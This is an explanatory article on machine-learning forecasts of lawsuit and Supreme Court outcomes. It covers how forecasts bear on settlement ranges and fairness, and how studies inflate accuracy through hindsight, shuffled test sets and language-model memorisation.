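# Machine Forecasts of Court Cases and the Fairness of Settlements

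## How cases end in a deal, and what a forecast adds

A litigation forecast is an estimate, made before a court case ends, of how the case will end or how much money will change hands. Lawyers have always made such estimates from experience. Lawyers, clients, insurers and litigation funders (investors who pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds) now also get them from machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in the records of past cases and applies them to a new one. Forecasts are useful in large part for bargaining. Two sides who can each estimate what a judge would decide may agree on a payment without going to judgment. A person accused of a crime may make a plea bargain, pleading guilty in return for a lesser charge or sentence. Whether the deal is fair depends in part on how good the forecast was and who had it.

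### How few cases reach trial

US federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. In 1990 the share was 4.3%. In England and Wales, claimants brought 1,938,259 civil claims in 2025 and 54,414 claims went to trial, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data*. That is just under 3%, but the figure is rough because many claims tried in one year began in an earlier one.

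In both England and the United States, many cases that end without a trial do not end in a settlement. Most English claims go uncontested. Defendants contested 279,069 in 2025, and Law Gazette (2026) reported that 94% of the 368,000 judgments between April and June 2026 were default judgments, which a court typically enters when the defendant does not respond. In the United States, Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, ran machine-learning models over the docket sheets (the court's running log of each case) of 346,916 federal civil cases filed in 2016 and 2017. They found that the parties had resolved about 57% by agreement, in full or in part. A resolution is partial if, for example, the plaintiff settles with one defendant and continues against another. They also traced the figure lawyers often repeat, that 95% of cases settle, to studies that subtracted trials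 from filings and labelled the remainder "settlement".

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) found a lower settlement rate in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*. Of 102,721 state and federal cases in 12 states, 34% settled, plaintiffs won 22% and plaintiffs lost 44%. Part of the gap probably comes from differing definitions. Lera and colleagues gave each case a single ending and counted a settlement only where the record identified one, so they may have counted some private deals as losses because the file showed only a dismissal. *The Visible Trial*, which covers federal filings from 1980 to 2019, confirms the long decline in trials but finds that judges still resolve many disputes without a trial, by ruling on them or by signalling how they see each side's case. So nearly all civil cases end without a trial, and in these two American samples roughly a third to three-fifths involved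 a deal.

Criminal convictions result from an agreement, or at least an admission, even more often. Of the 66,662 people whom US federal courts sentenced in fiscal 2025, 65,099 (97.7%) had pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials in Each Circuit and District*. The share was lowest for murder, at 74.8%, and was 99.7% for immigration offences, the largest group. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) recorded 55,889 guilty pleas and 5,360 convictions after trial in 2025–26 in the Crown Court, which hears the more serious cases. For the magistrates' courts, the CPS's *Casework statistics* list 316,533 guilty pleas and 15,666 convictions after trial. These figures cover only people who were convicted. Among all Crown Court defendants who entered a plea in late 2025, 61% pleaded guilty to all counts, according to the Ministry of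 Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026). Not every guilty plea is a bargain, because some defendants admit the offence without any promise in return.

### The settlement range

The standard account of such deals takes its name from Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser's 1979 article on divorce, "Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law". Divorcing couples mostly set their own terms, but each spouse knows roughly what a court would order if the talks failed, and neither has much reason to accept less. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Big Data*, Stevenson and Wagoner (2015) apply the idea to forecasts drawn from litigation records. They start from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1897 definition of law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

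Suppose a plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning a $100,000 claim, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. If she refuses to settle, she can expect half of $100,000 minus her own $10,000, which is $40,000. This is her walk-away value, the amount a party expects from going to trial after its own costs. The defendant can expect to pay half of $100,000 plus his own $10,000, which is $60,000. Any sum between $40,000 and $60,000 leaves both of them better off than a trial would, so this is the settlement range.

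The range is $20,000 wide because settling saves the two sides that much in combined trial costs. If those costs were halved, the range would narrow to $45,000–$55,000, and if a trial cost nothing, it would shrink to the single figure of $50,000. Thompson (2024) argues in *AI and the law* that software that makes lawyers more productive therefore weakens the incentive to settle, because it makes litigation cheaper.

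Each side, though, works from its own estimate of the plaintiff's chances, and the two estimates need not agree.

| Plaintiff's estimate of her chances | Defendant's estimate of her chances | Plaintiff accepts at least | Defendant pays at most | Settlement range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $40,000 | $60,000 | $40,000–$60,000 |
| 60% | 60% | $50,000 | $70,000 | $50,000–$70,000 |
| 65% | 50% | $55,000 | $60,000 | $55,000–$60,000 |
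| 75% | 50% | $65,000 | $60,000 | none |
| 50% | 25% | $40,000 | $35,000 | none |
| 30% | 50% | $20,000 | $60,000 | $20,000–$60,000 |

A settlement range exists if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by no more than the combined trial costs divided by the sum at stake. In the example, the limit is $20,000 divided by $100,000, or 20 percentage points. George Priest and Benjamin Klein built their 1984 theory of why disputes go to trial on this condition. As Lera and colleagues summarise it, a case is tried when the two estimates differ by more than settling would save. The example assumes that each side pays its own costs, as is usual in the United States. If the loser pays both sides' costs, as is usual in England, the range at 50% is still $40,000 to $60,000, but the limit falls to about 17 points, because a side that is optimistic about winning also expects the other side to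 pay its lawyers.

A plaintiff who underestimates her case, as in the last row of the table, makes a deal easier, and she may accept $25,000 for a claim that was worth $40,000 to her even after the cost of a trial. An accurate forecast can bring the estimates of an optimistic plaintiff and an optimistic defendant closer together if they share it, and so create a range of acceptable settlements where there was none. If only one side has the forecast, that side can use it to see how far the other has misjudged the case. The range still leaves the price open, because $41,000 and $59,000 are both inside it, and the $18,000 difference goes to whoever bargains better.

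A criminal defendant can do the same calculation in years of prison. His walk-away value is the chance of conviction multiplied by the sentence he would get after losing at trial. That sentence includes the trial penalty, the extra punishment for having gone to trial.

### Repeat players and one-shot parties

Some kinds of litigants tend to bargain better than others. In 1974 the American legal scholar Marc Galanter divided litigants into repeat players, who litigate often, and one-shot parties, who litigate once or only rarely. An insurer is a repeat player, and a person injured in a car crash is a one-shot party. The repeat player can also be the one suing, as in debt-collection suits, where a company that sues constantly typically faces an individual debtor. Engstrom (2023), in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, cites a Pew Charitable Trusts estimate that these suits rose in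 the United States from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, when they made up roughly a quarter of civil cases.

Having many cases is by itself a large advantage in bargaining. An insurer that takes 1,000 claims like the one above to trial can expect to pay about $60 million, including costs. If the cases are independent of one another, the total will be within about $3 million of that figure roughly 19 times in 20. The injured person has only one case, and a trial leaves her either $90,000 ahead or $10,000 behind. If she cannot afford to lose $10,000, she may sensibly accept $30,000, even though that is below her calculated walk-away value, and an insurer that knows this can offer it.

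Money and time both favour insurers over individual claimants. In England and Wales the median wait for a trial in the larger civil claims was 55.9 weeks in April to June 2026, as Law Gazette reported. An insurer with thousands of files can treat that as an ordinary delay, but a claimant who is off work may have rent due. Repeat players such as insurers also have specialists at hand and low start-up costs, as Engstrom notes, and they can try to shape the law as well as win individual cases. They do this by settling cases likely to set a precedent against them and fighting those likely to set a useful one.

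Information is the difference that matters most for forecasting. Settlements are largely confidential, but an insurer has its own files on what thousands of earlier claimants accepted. A claimant has no comparable records, though she can hire a lawyer whose experience with many similar claims makes up for some of the gap. Stevenson and Wagoner were hopeful, arguing that litigation data could teach a lawyer within minutes what once took thirty years of practice to learn, such as how often a judge grants a certain motion or when an opponent tends to settle. Engstrom expects the data to favor repeat players instead, at least for some years, because they hold the most useful records. Both views are predictions about the technology's effects, not measurements of what claimants received.

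### Judging a forecast: base rate and calibration

A party who uses a forecast in the calculation above needs to know how good it is, and an accuracy figure does not help much without the base rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common outcome. If plaintiffs lose 80 out of 100 cases in a court, someone who always predicts a loss is right 80% of the time, so a program that is 82% accurate there improves on the base rate by two percentage points. Lera and colleagues report both numbers for their model, which made a new forecast each time a document was filed in a case. It predicted the correct outcome (win, loss or settlement) for 61% of documents, while always guessing settlement would have been right for 45%.

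To bargain, the parties need a probability that the plaintiff will win, and probabilities require a different check, called calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the results, so plaintiffs should win about 70% of the cases it gives a 70% chance of a win. If they win only 50% of those cases, the forecaster is overconfident. In the worked case, a plaintiff who is told 70% when the true chance is 50% will hold out for $60,000, the most the defendant would pay, instead of $40,000.

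Calibration alone is not enough. In a court where half of all plaintiffs win, a forecaster who answers "50%" to every question is perfectly calibrated but tells nobody anything about their own case. A negotiator wants a forecast that moves away from the average and is still right when it does. In the study by Lera and colleagues, forecasts that gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability were correct 95–97% of the time, but they covered only about one document in twenty. Forecasts in the middle of the scale were correct about half the time.

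### Four tests of a fair settlement

Even a perfect forecast does not determine whether a deal is fair, and people who argue about the fairness of settlements often mean different things by "fair". Four tests cover most of the disagreement.

By one test, a settlement is fair if it is close to the expected award, meaning what a court would probably have given. In the worked case, that is about $50,000 before costs. A forecast is directly relevant to this test because it estimates the expected award.

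Another, stricter standard is legal entitlement, by which a settlement is fair if it is close to what the law provides on the true facts. A plaintiff who lost $100,000 is entitled to all of it if the defendant caused the loss and to nothing if he did not. If she has a 50% chance of winning, a $50,000 settlement equals her expected award but is $50,000 away from her entitlement in either case.

The conflict is greater when courts do not apply the law as written. Suppose a statute gives tenants three times any deposit that a landlord wrongly keeps. A landlord kept $1,000, so the tenant is entitled to $3,000, but judges in the local court routinely order the return of only the $1,000. An accurate forecast based on their judgments will be $1,000. If the tenant is sure to win and a hearing costs each side $200, the settlement range runs from $800 to $1,200. A deal at $1,000 passes the expected-award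 test but gives the tenant a third of what the statute provides. No landlord who knows how the court rules would pay $3,000, and a better forecast only makes him more certain that he doesn't have to.

Equal treatment means that like cases get like results. Two people with the same injury and the same evidence should not receive $20,000 and $55,000 because one of them had a tougher lawyer. Software can help by applying the same formula to every file. But an insurer that cut every offer by a fifth would also meet this standard. According to Engstrom, some insurers' claims software has made offers both more consistent and lower.

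The test of understanding is whether the person who signs knows what she is giving up. A claimant who takes $45,000 believing that a trial would bring her $10,000 gets a reasonable sum but does not make an informed choice. A harder case is the claimant who knows the odds exactly and takes $30,000 because she has run out of money. She understands the bargain, but Alexander and colleagues note that scholars have long doubted whether settlements reached this way reflect real agreement. They cite Owen Fiss, who argued in 1984 that a settlement may be unfair when one side has far less to spend on the case. A forecast could have shown this claimant what her case was worth, but she would still have had no money for rent until the trial.

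## Checking that a prediction was made before the outcome was known

A claimant deciding whether to accept a $45,000 settlement has only the file as it stands that day, so a forecast helps her only if the program works from the same kind of file. Most published accuracy figures for court predictions come from an easier task, in which the program reads a document that a judge wrote after deciding the case, usually with the result removed, and works out what the result was. This may be useful for sorting old judgments, but the program's accuracy at it is a poor guide to how it would do on a pending case. A reader can usually tell which task a study used from how the researchers built the forecast.

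### Choosing what to predict, and when

The builder first chooses what the program will predict, which could be a judge's ruling on a motion (a request for a decision during the case), the winner, the sum awarded, or whether the parties will settle. The choice matters because the settlement range depends on both the chance of winning and the sum, so a program that predicts only winners provides only part of what is needed to calculate it.

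A target can also leave out most of the people who would want a forecast. Researchers often use the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, because it publishes its judgments in a standard layout. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) cites figures showing that in 2015 the court gave 891 judgments on the merits and turned away roughly 83,700 applications at an earlier stage. A program trained only on the judgments has no data on the rejected applications, so if it gives a 60% chance of a violation, that figure applies only to a case that has already passed a stage where about 99 in 100 fail. Settlements remove cases from the record of judgments in a similar way, which is the selection effect. Readers can catch this problem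 by checking how many cases the researchers left out and why.

The builder must also set when the prediction is made, because a case gets easier to predict as it goes on. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, describes an American experiment in which Branting and colleagues used programs to predict whether the bar association would investigate misconduct complaints against lawyers. They scored the programs by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how often a program is right when it predicts an outcome with how many of the cases with that outcome it catches. Using only the text of the complaint, which is all a program would have on the day the complaint arrives, the best program scored 0.52. Adding background information such as the lawyer's history raised the score to 0.55, and adding the codes that intake staff assigned after reading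 the complaint raised it to 0.70.

A good study therefore attaches a date or a stage to every prediction, as Lera and colleagues did.

### Gathering the record as it stood

Next the builder collects what the file of each past case contained at the chosen moment. This is often the hardest step, because courts publish documents from the end of a case far more readily than those from its beginning. The study has leakage if the input includes anything that existed only once the outcome was known. The crudest example is a sentence announcing the result that was left in the text. Leakage can also come from numbers, such as a court database's total count of filings in a case, which nobody knows until the case closes.

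The most common leak, which is harder to see, comes from how judges describe the facts. A judge who has decided for one side tends to present the facts in a way that leads to that decision, and to leave out those that turned out not to matter. *The Law and NLP* (2023), a review of research on legal language processing, raises this objection to judgment prediction, which was the most common task in the work it covered.

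The study by Aletras and colleagues shows how the problem arises even when researchers are careful. They took 584 Strasbourg cases on torture and degrading treatment, fair trial, or private life, half of which were violations. They removed the part of each judgment that announces the result and trained a program on the words and phrases in the rest. The program was right 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The account of the background facts was the most informative part of the judgment, and the program was right 76% of the time using that part alone.

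Aletras and colleagues had no access to the applications or the lawyers' briefs, so they used the facts as the Court described them in its judgments, which they called a "crude" proxy. They acknowledged that the Court might have shaped the facts to fit its decision, but argued that the effect was probably limited because the Court mostly relies on what national courts have already found, and the parties seldom dispute the facts themselves, only their legal meaning.

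Medvedeva and colleagues tested this in 2021. For roughly 15–20% of applications, the Court sends the accused government a summary of the facts with a list of questions, often years before it gives judgment, and it publishes these summaries. The researchers could therefore train the same three programs twice on one set of cases, once using the facts as given in the judgment and once using the earlier summary. In each round they trained on cases from earlier years and tested on cases from the following year.

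| Year of judgment | Test cases | Always guessing "violation" | Best program, facts from the judgment | Best program, earlier summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 519 | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| 2019 | 540 | 58% | 92% | 67% |
| 2020 | 509 | 67% | 62% | 65% |

For 2019, the best program beat the base rate by 34 percentage points when it worked from the judgment and by 9 when it worked from the summary. Tests on 2016 and 2017 showed the same pattern. In 2020 the scores from judgments fell sharply, and the programs did not beat the base rate with either kind of input. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length of the cases, their vocabulary and the mix of countries, but could not explain the drop. Their programs had trained on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, which is a disadvantage in a year when two-thirds of the cases were violations, but the programs working from summaries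 had trained the same way.

I would be a mistake to put the whole 25-point gap for 2019 down to leakage.

The summary gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment's facts also draw on the government's reply and the Court's own inquiries. Some of that material existed before the decision, and a lawyer in the case would have known it. The researchers ruled out length as the reason programs predicted better from judgments than from summaries. When they cut the judgments' facts to the length of the summaries, the simplest program did about as well as before. The advantage therefore comes from some mixture of hindsight and evidence that arrived after the summary but before the decision, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

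Medvedeva and colleagues proposed keeping "forecasting" for programs whose input predates the decision, and calling the rest "classification". A reader can apply this distinction by checking a study's description of its data to see who wrote the input text, and when.

### Training on earlier cases, testing on later ones

Finally, the builder trains the program on some cases and tests it on others. A common shortcut is to choose the test cases at random. Aletras and colleagues split their cases into ten parts and tested the program on each part after training it on the other nine. With a random split like this, a program can be tested on a case from 2008 after learning from one decided in 2012, which a forecaster in 2008 could not have done. Law and society also change between earlier and later cases. For example, the right to respect for correspondence covered different disputes before email.

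In a study published in 2020, members of the same Groningen group as Medvedeva measured how much shuffling the cases raises a program's measured accuracy. On shuffled cases, their program was right 77% of the time for the three Convention articles with the most data. They then trained it on cases up to 2013 and tested it on cases from 2014 to 2017, and also tried leaving a ten-year gap between the training and test cases. Average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, dropping further as the gap widened. Since half the cases were violations, the program's lead over guessing shrank from 27 percentage points to between 8 and 18.

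Having fewer training cases does not explain most of this, because a shuffled sample cut to the same size scored almost as well as the full one. It may explain part of the drop at ten years, where the training set was much smaller still. The test removed one source of inflated scores, but the other remained because all of these figures still came from the text of judgments.

The same researchers predicted 65% of shuffled cases correctly using only the judges' surnames. An applicant does not know at the outset which judges will sit, so even a simple fact about a case can be unavailable when the prediction is made.

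A study that tests its model on later cases normally gives the years covered by the training and test sets. If it mentions only "cross-validation" or "a random 20%", the cases were probably shuffled without regard to date.

### How many studies were forecasting

In 2023 Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found that only 12 (7%) did. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) cited that count in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*. They compared the other studies to teaching to the test and noted that accuracy was much lower in the few that made real predictions. They concluded that nobody should use such systems to make decisions or final recommendations, though a well-tested one might warn lawyers of common errors in their briefs.

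Researchers typically extract the facts from a judgment and leave the verdict out, as Aletras and colleagues tried to do. Kapoor and colleagues therefore overstate the field's fault when they describe it as feeding the program text that contains the verdict. But a study that uses facts taken from the judgment is still not a forecast.

The count of 12 covers the literature up to 2023, and some later work is better. Lera and colleagues forecast American cases from documents as they arrived. For Strasbourg, the 2021 study released a dataset that links the early summaries to the eventual results, so other researchers can run a proper forecast. But researchers can rarely get claim forms, responses and other documents from before a decision, particularly in Britain, according to *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), which examines leakage in the judgments of the UK Employment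 Tribunal. Studies based on the text of judgments have therefore kept appearing.

### When the model may have read the result

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are trained on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, which may include the judgment itself or news reports about it. Even if a researcher gives the model only what the parties knew at the time, it can repeat the outcome from its training text instead of predicting it, and inspecting the case file will not reveal this.

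One way to detect memorisation is to compare a model's results on either side of its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of the original GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021. It solved ten out of ten easy competition programming problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. A sudden drop like that is strong evidence of memorisation, but the absence of a drop is much weaker evidence against it, because a company may have trained the model further on newer material.

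Telling a model to ignore later events does not work well. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), which tests three language models on 2,769 yes-or-no forecasts, explains that a model cannot reliably tell which of its knowledge is out of bounds. It proposes using separate software to check each claim and let only verified ones into the forecast. Web searches can also expose a model to later information, even with a date filter, a problem covered in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). For example, a page first published before a judgment may since have gained a paragraph about the result.

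It is less clear how much memory matters for court cases. *TEMPO* (2026) treats them as less exposed to it than its other two tasks, ranking stocks and predicting athletes' pay. It still added control cases from after February 2026, later than the cutoffs of both models it used. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early experiments models had memorised Strasbourg cases, especially much-discussed ones.

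The most dependable remedy is to test only on cases decided after the cutoff, and Raina and colleagues partly did this. They collected 30 freedom-of-expression cases that the Court had published from April 2025 onwards. For each case, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts and the relevant national law, about 5,000 words in total, and asked it to reason to a conclusion of "violation" or "no violation". They tried three sets of instructions: a basic one, one with a legal expert's step-by-step method, and one in which the model first derived a method from the Court's own guide.

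The study reports results for 22 distinct cases. The model got 18 right with the basic instructions and 17 with each of the other sets of instructions. Always answering "violation" would also have got 17 right. Law students judged the reasoning most thorough when the model used the expert's method, but that method did not produce more correct predictions. The study gives no sign that the model beats the base rate, though it cannot show that the model is useless at this task either, because with so few cases, 18 out of 22 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 61% to 93%.

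Information about the outcomes could also have reached the model in three ways, most of which Raina and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5.4's training data runs to 31 August 2025, so it could have included roughly half of the cases. The facts came from the judgments themselves. The model was also given a list of the precedents that the Court cited in its reasoning, which no party would have had beforehand. All three should have made the task easier, which makes the result even less encouraging.

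Raina and colleagues point out that the newest model has the latest cutoff and so the fewest clean cases to test it on, and that by the time enough judgments have accumulated, it is no longer the newest. One way round this is to record forecasts for pending cases now and wait for the judgments. Strasbourg would suit this well because the Court publishes its summaries long before it decides.

### A checklist, applied to one figure

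*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) reports F1 scores of up to 92.85% for predicting where a child will live after the parents separate. The data are rulings by French appeal courts. The highest scores came from models each trained on a single judge's past rulings, while a model trained on many judges' rulings reached 82.63%. The questions below also apply to figures in advertisements.

| Question | The 92.85% figure |
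|---|---|
| What does the program predict? | Whether the child lives with the mother, the father or both. The study leaves out 966 rulings with rarer outcomes. |
| When could someone have made the prediction? | Only after the ruling, because a language model extracted the input from the text of the decision. |
| Are the test cases later than the training cases? | The rulings date from 2007 to 2017, so look for the years on each side of the split. There are 18,937 rulings from 10,306 cases, so also check that brothers and sisters stayed on the same side. |
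| Could the model have memorised the result? | This is a smaller worry here, since the models making the predictions learned from the extracted data and not from the web. |
| What is the base rate? | Always answering "the mother" would be right 67% of the time. Its F1 score would be anywhere from 27% to 67%, depending on how one averages the three outcomes. |
| Is the figure typical or the best of many? | It is the best result among many single-judge models. |

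For anyone bargaining over a pending appeal, the second answer means that 92.85% is not the chance that such a program would predict the case correctly. Zambrano was instead asking whether it matters which judge decides. Both kinds of model worked from the same sort of input, so hindsight in the rulings does less damage to a comparison between them than to either score alone.

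## How accurate machine forecasts are, and how they compare with lawyers

For ordinary lawsuits, the best evidence comes from Lera and colleagues, whose model made each forecast using only what was in the court file at the time. They trained it on the earliest 80% of their 102,721 American civil cases, by start date, and tested it on the latest 20%. They also excluded the document that ended each case and everything filed on or after that document's date. The model's 61% accuracy, against a base rate of 45%, is therefore free of the hindsight that inflates scores based on the text of judgments.

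### How the model makes a forecast

Lera and colleagues treat a case as a series of documents, such as the complaint, the defendant's answer, motions and court orders. Their study covers 835,190 documents. They use a large language model to answer a fixed list of questions about each one, including who is suing whom, how much money the plaintiff wants, whether anyone has admitted fault and whether the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss. The language model only turns the file into data. A simpler statistical model forecasts the outcome from 98 features that describe the case up to that point.

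The five features that contributed most to the forecasts were all plaintiffs' win rates in similar past cases. To find these cases, software converts the text of each file into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that files with similar facts and arguments get similar lists. For each new filing, it finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar cases among those that ended before the new case began, and calculates how often the plaintiffs won. An experienced lawyer does much the same from memory. The past records of the judge and the law firms added little, perhaps because their influence already shows in the pleadings and in how similar cases ended.

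The forecast comes from gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree asks a short series of questions about the features, for example whether the defendant is a company and then whether plaintiffs won more than 40% of the similar cases. The answers determine a small adjustment to the probabilities. The software builds trees in 500 rounds, and each round corrects some of the error left by earlier rounds. The result is three probabilities, for a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement, which add up to 100%. A random forest, a different method, was right 63% of the time on the same data, so the choice of method has little effect on accuracy.

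Accuracy measures only how often the outcome the model rated most likely occurred. Lera and colleagues also report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the model ranks cases. The AUC for wins is the chance that the model gave a higher probability of a win to a random document from a case the plaintiff won than to a random document from a case she did not win. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.81 for wins, 0.79 for losses and 0.74 for settlements.

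When the model rated a win as the most likely outcome, it was right 77% of the time, but it did so for only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs won. A lawyer who used it to pick out winning claims would miss most of them. The model correctly predicted settlement for 84% of the documents from settled cases, but 43% of its settlement forecasts were wrong.

The 61% accuracy is measured across documents, so a case with 50 filings counts 50 times as much as a case with one. Accuracy fell to 54% when Lera and colleagues trained the model on some states and tested it on others. A litigant in Ohio therefore has reason to ask whether a forecasting program has learned from Ohio cases.

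### Which cases are predictable

Lera and colleagues compared kinds of case by measuring how evenly each forecast was spread over the three outcomes. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% is fairly clear, while one that gives each outcome a third is uninformative. By this measure, tort cases, which include most injury claims, were the most predictable, and disputes over business, intellectual property and property were the least. Cases in state courts were easier to forecast than cases in federal courts, and cases with a company on either side were harder than those between individuals.

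Long cases were harder to predict from their first filing. Among cases of the same length, forecasts were about as uncertain late in the case as at the start, even though the two sides had since set out their arguments and the judge had ruled on motions. A party who delays an offer to see more filings should not, on average, expect a more certain forecast. The parties may still learn a good deal in the meantime, because much of what they exchange never reaches the court file.

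Adding more information helped mainly in cases that were already clear. Lera and colleagues compared the full model with a basic version that lacked the text, the similar cases and the records of judges and law firms. The basic version was right 58% of the time, only three points less than the full model. In the clearest fifteenth of documents, the two versions predicted different outcomes just 3% of the time, and the full model was right in 90% of those instances. In the least clear fifteenth, their predictions differed 45% of the time, and the basic version was right slightly more often.

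Lera and colleagues suggest two explanations, which their data cannot separate. The law may leave the outcome of some disputes open, or the deciding facts, such as how a witness will come across, may be missing from the file. The pattern also follows partly from how they define a hard case. A case counts as hard if the full model still spreads its probabilities evenly after using all the information. This definition excludes from the hard group any case in which the extra information pointed clearly to one outcome.

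By the same measure, only about a quarter of the clearest documents came from cases that settled, compared with more than half of those that were somewhat less clear and about a third of the most uncertain. This is unexpected, because in theory the two sides in a clear case have little to disagree about and should settle most readily. Lera and colleagues think many clear cases are never negotiated, because a defendant who is sure to lose may not respond and a judge may throw out a hopeless claim. They add that the measure itself produces part of the pattern, since near-certain forecasts are usually of a win or a loss rather than a settlement.

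### Settlements that look like losses

The study counts a private settlement as a loss for the plaintiff when the court file shows only a dismissal, which is a serious flaw for anyone bargaining over a settlement. Lera and colleagues found that 34% of cases settled and counted 44% as losses, but they cite a 2009 study by Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers that put the settlement rate at about two-thirds in two federal districts. If two-thirds of the cases in their own sample also settled, about three-quarters of the losses they counted would be settlements. The true share is probably lower, because their sample includes state courts, where many defendants never contest the claim and so never negotiate.

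This affects even the model's most reliable forecasts. Forecasts that gave a loss more than 90% probability were right 95% of the time, but they counted as right if the case ended in either a judgment for the defendant or a dismissal. A plaintiff who gets such a forecast cannot tell from it whether people with similar claims were paid. An insurer that reads it as a 90% chance of paying nothing may offer her too little.

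### The US Supreme Court

Researchers have often used the US Supreme Court to compare programs with people because it has a complete public record and a large following. But few settlements depend on the Court, which hears about 60 argued cases a year and mostly decides whether to reverse or affirm a lower court.

The best-known comparison covered the U.S. Supreme Court term that began in October 2002. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) recounts how Theodore Ruger and colleagues (2004) compared a program's predictions with those of 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, each of whom predicted only cases in their own field. The program used six facts about a case, such as the type of party bringing the appeal and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. Both the program and the experts made their predictions before oral argument. The program got 75% of the cases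 right and the experts 59%. When several experts had predicted the same case, taking their majority view raised their score to 66%.

The program and the experts predicted individual justices' votes almost equally well, getting 67–68% right. Accuracy on votes can differ from accuracy on cases, as Legalytics also points out in its analysis of the 2025 term. When the justices decide a case by five votes to four, a forecaster can get eight of the nine votes right and still name the wrong winner. A litigant needs to know who will win, so accuracy on cases matters more to her.

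In 2017 Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman extended the approach to decisions from 1816 to 2015. Their program, trained only on terms before the one it was predicting, got 72% of votes and 70% of case outcomes right.

Stiglitz further trained Llama 3.1, a language model, on the briefs, lower-court rulings and oral arguments from the 2010 to 2023 terms. He then tested it on the 2024 term, making each forecast as of the end of the oral argument. He also ran the two older programs on the same term for a direct comparison.

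| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Method of Ruger and colleagues (2004) | 68% | 72% |
| Method of Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), using only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Players of FantasySCOTUS, an online prediction contest | about 80% | 76% |

The first row matters for reading the others because the Court reverses most of the rulings it reviews. It chooses its own cases and tends to pick rulings that it suspects are wrong. The older programs predicted votes slightly better than guessing "reverse" every time, but neither did better at predicting case outcomes.

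Stiglitz's model beat the constant guess at predicting case outcomes, but the evidence is weak. Of the term's 56 cases, the model got 46 right and the constant guess got 41. The two differed only in the nine cases where the model predicted "affirm", and the model was right in seven of them. Someone tossing a coin for those nine would do at least as well about one time in eleven. The model beat the FantasySCOTUS players by only about three cases. The players had the advantage that they could read press commentary and change their predictions until shortly before each ruling. But Stiglitz used other language models to extract the features of each case, and if their training data included news of the rulings, information about the outcomes may have leaked into those features.

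The model's probabilities may be more useful than its hit rate. Stiglitz sorted the predicted votes into ten bands by the model's probability of reversal and checked how often the justices voted to reverse in each band. The predicted and actual reversal rates differed by about six percentage points on average. As far as Stiglitz knows, nobody had reported such a calibration check for Supreme Court forecasts before.

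Stiglitz also reports the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with a reversal counted as 1 and anything else as 0. Lower scores are better. The model scored 0.17 on votes, which he compares with 0.35 for a forecaster who is always certain of a reversal. That baseline is weak, since always giving a 65% chance of reversal would score 0.23. On whole cases the model scored 0.16, while always giving a 73% chance would score 0.20. The model's probabilities therefore carry information about the individual case, but considerably less than the comparison with 0.35 suggests.

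Most of the model's mistakes followed the same pattern. When it had little useful information about a case, it predicted the most common outcome. The Court unanimously affirmed the lower court in six cases, and the model predicted only one of them. A program that forecasts ordinary lawsuits can make the same kind of mistake, so a claimant with an unusual case may get a figure that mostly reflects other people's cases.

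### General-purpose language models

A lawyer is more likely to ask a chatbot for a forecast than to train a model. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, July 2026) reported how well Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted every argued case of the Supreme Court's 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes came from the Court's ordinary division between conservatives and liberals and owed little to analysis of the case.

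For example, suppose a model predicts in every case that the Court's six conservative justices will outvote its three liberal ones. If the Court unanimously takes the conservatives' side, the model still names the right winner and gets six of the nine votes right, even though it wrongly expected an ideological split. The four models often predicted ideological splits that didn't happen, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

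Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* tested a popular AI model less formally a year earlier and found the same bias. Given the briefs from each case of the 2024 term, the model predicted that 21% of the decisions would be unanimous, but 42% were.

Other results for general-purpose models look better. Stiglitz cites a 2026 study by Amit Haim and colleagues in which several of these models correctly predicted between 76% and 82% of the cases from the 2023 term, slightly fewer than human crowds did that year. For a term that far back, it is important to check that the models' training data ended before the rulings.

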